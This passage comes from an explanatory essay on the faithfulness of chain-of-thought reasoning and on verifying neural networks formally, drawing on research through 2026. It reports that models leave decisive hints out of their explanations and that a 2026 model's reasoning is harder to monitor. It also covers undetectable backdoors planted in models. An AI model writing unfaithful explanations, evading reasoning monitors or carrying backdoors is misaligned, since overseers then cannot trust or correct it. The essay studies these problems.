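So about half of the incomplete explanations would have passed a perfect check of their logic. As Richards and colleagues point out, the study shows that such cases exist, but it can't show how common they are when nobody plants anything in the prompt. Some of the switches may also have been accidents, because any change to a prompt can change an answer. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on arithmetic problems rose by only 2.6 percentage points when the prompt included the correct answer. In some cases, the guess may have helped the model find a derivation that it then actually used.

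Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation can omit a hint and still be faithful, because a network performs huge numbers of small operations at once and any prose explanation has to leave things out. They ran hint tests on three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations failed in every setting. But many of the failed explanations still affected the answer. When the researchers replaced them with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting.

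They also sampled several explanations for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. When the prompt attributed the hint to a professor, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% within 16 attempts. A single explanation could still omit the hint most of the time. If each had a 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata, or took the form of black squares beside an answer, sampling more explanations hardly raised the rate.

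Zaman and Srivastava are right that "incomplete" is often the better word. But whichever word we use, an explanation that omits the decisive reason doesn't tell someone why a model turned down a loan application. Passing the test is also weak evidence, because a model that mentions the planted hint may still omit influences that nobody planted.

### Changing the reasoning itself

Other tests keep the question the same and change the chain of thought. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes four such changes, each meant to test a different way the text could mislead.

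| Change | Sign of a problem | What the test can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer | The answer stays the same, so the rest of the text made no difference | Text that affects the answer but misdescribes why |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The answer stays the same, so the model may be ignoring the text | A model that noticed the mistake and recovered |
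| Replace the reasoning with dots | The answers are as good as before, so the extra computing time did the work | A model that could use dots if someone trained it to |
| Reword the reasoning | The answers get worse, so the exact wording carried information | A code that survives rewording |

In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two and correctly got 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning, and the model calculated 6%. Since 6% wasn't among the answer choices, it picked 4.67% instead of 7.2%. On this problem the model was clearly using the written reasoning.

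In tests of a 2023 model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, the written reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time for algebra problems but less than 10% of the time for three sets of school science questions. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no improvement over having no reasoning, and rewording it did little harm. So where the reasoning helped this model, its content seemed to be responsible.

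Larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most of the tasks. But Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, found that larger models did better on a different test. They inserted random words into questions for 62 models and measured whether the explanations mentioned the inserted words more often when those words changed the answer. The two results are compatible, because a larger model may need its written reasoning less and still be better at naming what influenced its answer.

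Zhao, Sun and colleagues measured the effect of individual steps. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025), they slightly changed the numbers in a step, stopped the model right after it, and measured how much the model's confidence in its original final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The second measurement matters because a step can look unnecessary only because an earlier one contains the same information. The score is the average of the two changes, ignoring their signs. Here is an invented example:

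| Earlier steps | Confidence with the step intact | Confidence with the step changed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Changed | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

This step scores 0.15. The researchers call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. In a later update with 2026 models, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's reasoning on a standard set of competition mathematics problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Some of these steps were self-checks. In one example, a model wrote a correct check, but when the researchers altered the numbers before it, the model gave a wrong answer despite the check.

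Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, which supports the claim that many steps have little effect on the answer. But because the researchers stop the model right after each step, the score can miss a step, such as a plan, that affects the answer by shaping what the model writes next. Zhao, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture every causal path. The percentages therefore suggest that reasoning contains a lot of padding, but they don't measure exactly how much. Someone checking validity still can't skip a decorative step, because the written argument may depend on it.

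### Useful text that means nothing

Even if a model needs its text, the text may not mean what it appears to. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues showed this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example gave the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, before the solution. For some models, they shuffled the search steps so that every maze came with the steps for a different maze. They then tested each model on 1,000 new mazes of the same kind.

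| Training examples | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with valid search steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solutions only | 10.0% | None written |
| Correct search steps | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Search steps from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

The models learned to write irrelevant search steps, yet they solved the maze slightly more often than models trained on correct steps. The researchers suspect that consistent text helps regardless of its meaning. When they shuffled only some of the examples, performance first fell and then recovered as the share of shuffled examples increased.

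Further training can also improve a model's answers while making its written steps valid less often. Kambhampati's group took a model that had learned from correct steps on a different kind of maze and rewarded it for correct solutions. The share of mazes it solved rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its solutions with valid search steps fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The group points out in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) that most training of this kind rewards the answer and ignores the text before it.

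In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Subbarao Kambhampati says that a chain of thought may work like mumbling to jog one's memory, where it barely matters what the words are. The maze experiment shows that this is possible. It is much weaker evidence about large models, because they learned from an enormous amount of text in which the words before an answer were usually relevant to it. The words also seem to matter in Lanham and colleagues' television problem.

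### When a problem is too hard to do silently

The best reply to these results is that hard problems force a model to reason in text. A standard language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence before it outputs a token. If a problem needs a longer sequence of dependent steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Using a planted hint or answering a school science question doesn't require this, so it is unsurprising that models do both without relying on the text.

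Lanham and colleagues' results fit the reply. Written reasoning mattered most on the algebra problems, where the model got 28% right without it and 43% with it. They also found that models relied on it more for harder sums than for easier ones. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that models had trouble hiding what they were doing from a monitor when the task required written reasoning.

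The reply has two weaknesses. First, a model that needs to write something might not need to write it in plain language. In 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small models to solve certain artificial problems using strings of dots in place of readable reasoning, although Lanham and colleagues' model had gained nothing from dots. Second, how hard a task is depends on the model, and models keep improving.

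The second weakness became much more important in September 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra can do a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without any chain of thought, as Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning when instructed to. OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, so models may be able to evade monitoring mostly on tasks that need less reasoning. If so, the reply still holds for the hardest problems, but it covers fewer of them.

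Other developers report mixed results. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning is still legible and informative. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning in its latest models, but less of it in the more powerful ones. None of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and their methods differ, so no one can say whether the rates from 2025 still apply.

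A model's explanation can contain real information about the model without being a complete account of its computation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave one model another model's answer and explanation, and asked it to predict the other model's answer to a related question. The explanations improved the predictions for every model in the study, and they helped more when the model being predicted had written them than when an outside model had.

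Outsiders can't easily repeat the more direct tests on the strongest models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought, as Quanta Magazine notes. Most detailed experiments therefore use smaller models that anyone can download.

### Reading errors from the network's activity

Another approach is to examine the computation that produced the text. A network's internal activity is a long list of numbers for each token, and a person can't interpret most of them individually. Researchers can train a substitute for part of each layer, called a transcoder, which approximates that part's outputs using a small number of active "features". Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as multiplication.

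Researchers can use transcoders to draw an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced which others as the model computed the next token. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the strength of each link is the activity of the first feature multiplied by a weight. If a feature has an activity of 2 and the weight is 0.5, it contributes 1 to the next feature. This rule works because the researchers freeze the more complicated parts of the network at the values they have for one prompt, so each graph describes the computation for that prompt only.

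Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used such graphs to detect reasoning errors in Llama 3.1 8B. They drew a graph for each step of the model's reasoning and summarized it as numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from those numbers whether the step was correct. For arithmetic and Boolean logic problems, a program labeled each step as correct or incorrect. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, most labels came from a stronger language model.

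The table gives the chance, in percent, that the classifier ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50.

| Steps tested | Best other method | Trained on the same task | Trained only on arithmetic | Trained on all three tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 76.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 90.5 |
| Boolean logic | 58.8 | 75.9 | 61.6 | 65.2 |
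| GSM8K | 62.6 | 70.2 | 57.0 | 70.6 |

The graphs contain information about errors, and the classifier beat every method based on the model's confidence or on simpler summaries of its activity. But the signs of an error differ from task to task. A classifier trained only on arithmetic did barely better than guessing on GSM8K, even though those problems involve arithmetic.

The scores are also too low for practical checking. To catch 95% of wrong arithmetic steps, the classifier has to flag about 37% of the correct ones. If 20 steps in 1,000 are wrong, it flags 19 of them along with about 363 correct steps, so only about one in 20 flagged steps is actually wrong. To catch the same share of wrong steps on GSM8K, it would flag about 80% of the correct ones. The researchers describe the method as a scientific instrument and say it takes too much computing to be a practical checker.

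The main advantage of checking the model's computation is that it can suggest why a step went wrong. In one case, the model had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found that 5 + 9 is 14, but then multiplied by 7 before adding the other 7, and got 105. A graph of the model's computation showed that a feature associated with multiplication was unusually active. When the researchers set that feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added first and got the right answer, 147.

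This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the feature changed the reasoning. In a similar experiment on decorative steps, Zhao, Sun and colleagues found a direction in the network's internal activity that made a model rely more on a step. Adding that direction recovered up to about 51% of the cases in which a model had written a correct self-check and ignored it. These experiments show that researchers can sometimes find and fix a particular failure, but not that a step is valid whenever the graph looks normal, so this kind of checker isn't sound.

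### Why tests can't cover every input

All the methods so far examine particular answers. The strongest verification would be a proof that the network behaves correctly on every input. Testing can't provide this because there are too many possible prompts.

Even a very large test can miss failures. If a model makes no errors on a million randomly chosen prompts, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three in a million prompts of the same kind. At a billion prompts a day, that rate would still allow about 3,000 failures a day. The estimate also doesn't apply to other kinds of prompts, including ones designed to cause a failure.

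Such failures can be almost impossible to find by testing. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who trains a model can hide a backdoor in it, using the methods behind digital signatures. Anyone with the secret key can then change the model's output by slightly altering the input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only run the model has no practical way to find a single input on which its output differs from that of a model without the backdoor.

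### Exact proofs about small networks

A proof has to use the network's weights instead of a sample of its outputs. The simplest case is a network of ReLUs, units that add up their weighted inputs and output the result if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. Each unit is either on or off. If we know which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations, and a computer can quickly determine whether any input breaks a given rule. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

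Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that this problem is NP-complete. It therefore belongs to a large family of equally hard problems with no known method that is fast in every case. Another is deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z".

A network can represent that puzzle exactly. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and write "not z" as 1 − z. For each condition, the network computes

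1 − max(0, 1 − (x + y + (1 − z)))

The result is 1 if at least one part of the condition is true, and 0 otherwise. Inputs could be fractions, so the network also computes each input's distance from ½, which takes two ReLUs. Among numbers from 0 to 1, only 0 and 1 are exactly ½ away. Checking whether any input makes every condition equal 1 and every distance equal ½ is then the same as solving the puzzle. A fast method for verifying all ReLU networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

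This result describes the worst case, and real networks can be easier to verify. The same paper introduced a solver that avoids trying most of the combinations. Katz and colleagues used it on networks with 300 ReLUs that advise drones how to avoid collisions. They proved for many of these networks that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the output is never "no conflict".

Later programs handle much larger networks, including image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they usually prove something much narrower. For example, they might prove that no tiny change to the pixels of one photograph will alter the label the network gives it. In 2020 Zhouxing Shi and colleagues proved similar claims about transformers, the type of network behind language models. Their transformers had at most three layers, and the proofs covered slight changes to the numbers that represent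 one or two words in a sentence. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and a claim about all its prompts would have to cover far more than slight changes to a single prompt.

### Compact proofs

People who understand how a network works may be able to prove something about it without checking every case. Jason Gross and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained tiny transformers to find the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. A computer can try them all, which gives the model's exact accuracy and a baseline for judging shorter proofs.

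The shorter proofs use the network's mechanism, which is to pay most attention to the largest number in the list and copy it to the output. A proof can group many lists together and calculate the worst case for the whole group. For example, one group contains every list in which 50 appears once and the other three numbers are at most 40. If 50 still gets the highest score when the other numbers receive as much attention as possible and have the worst possible effect on the output, the network is right about every list in the group. That one calculation covers 4 × 41³ = 275,684 lists.

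Adding up the groups that pass gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The network may also be right about the other lists, but the proof doesn't show it. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of this proof and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and a more accurate understanding gave a higher guaranteed minimum. The main obstacle was the many small irregularities in a trained network's weights. Each does little harm, but without an explanation for them, the proof must allow for the case where they all push in the wrong direction at once.

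Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to another toy task, using small networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. A threefold speedup would make no difference for a language model. A useful proof would have to group almost all possible prompts, which would require an understanding of the model that nobody has.

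### Specifying "reasons validly"

A verifier needs an exact statement of what to prove, even with unlimited computing power. "The network returns the largest number" is exact, and so is a rule about when a drone may fly straight on, but "the model reasons validly" is not.

If a model's "logic" means that every written step follows from earlier ones, someone first has to define when one sentence of prose follows from another, which depends on which gaps the reader may fill and how the reader resolves ambiguities. If it means the computation inside the network, someone first has to define which patterns of activity count as premises and which as inferences. An attribution graph doesn't provide that definition, and the network that added 36 and 59 reached a correct answer without following any written steps.

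The specification is easier to make exact if the model writes only formal derivations, but it can still require too little or too much. A model that refuses every question never writes an invalid step, so the specification also has to require useful answers. It can't require a correct yes or no to every question about whether one statement follows from others in first-order logic, because Church and Turing proved that no program can answer them all.

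A weaker specification requires only that users never receive an invalid derivation. A sound checker can meet it by testing each derivation and withholding any that fail, so nobody has to prove anything about the network.
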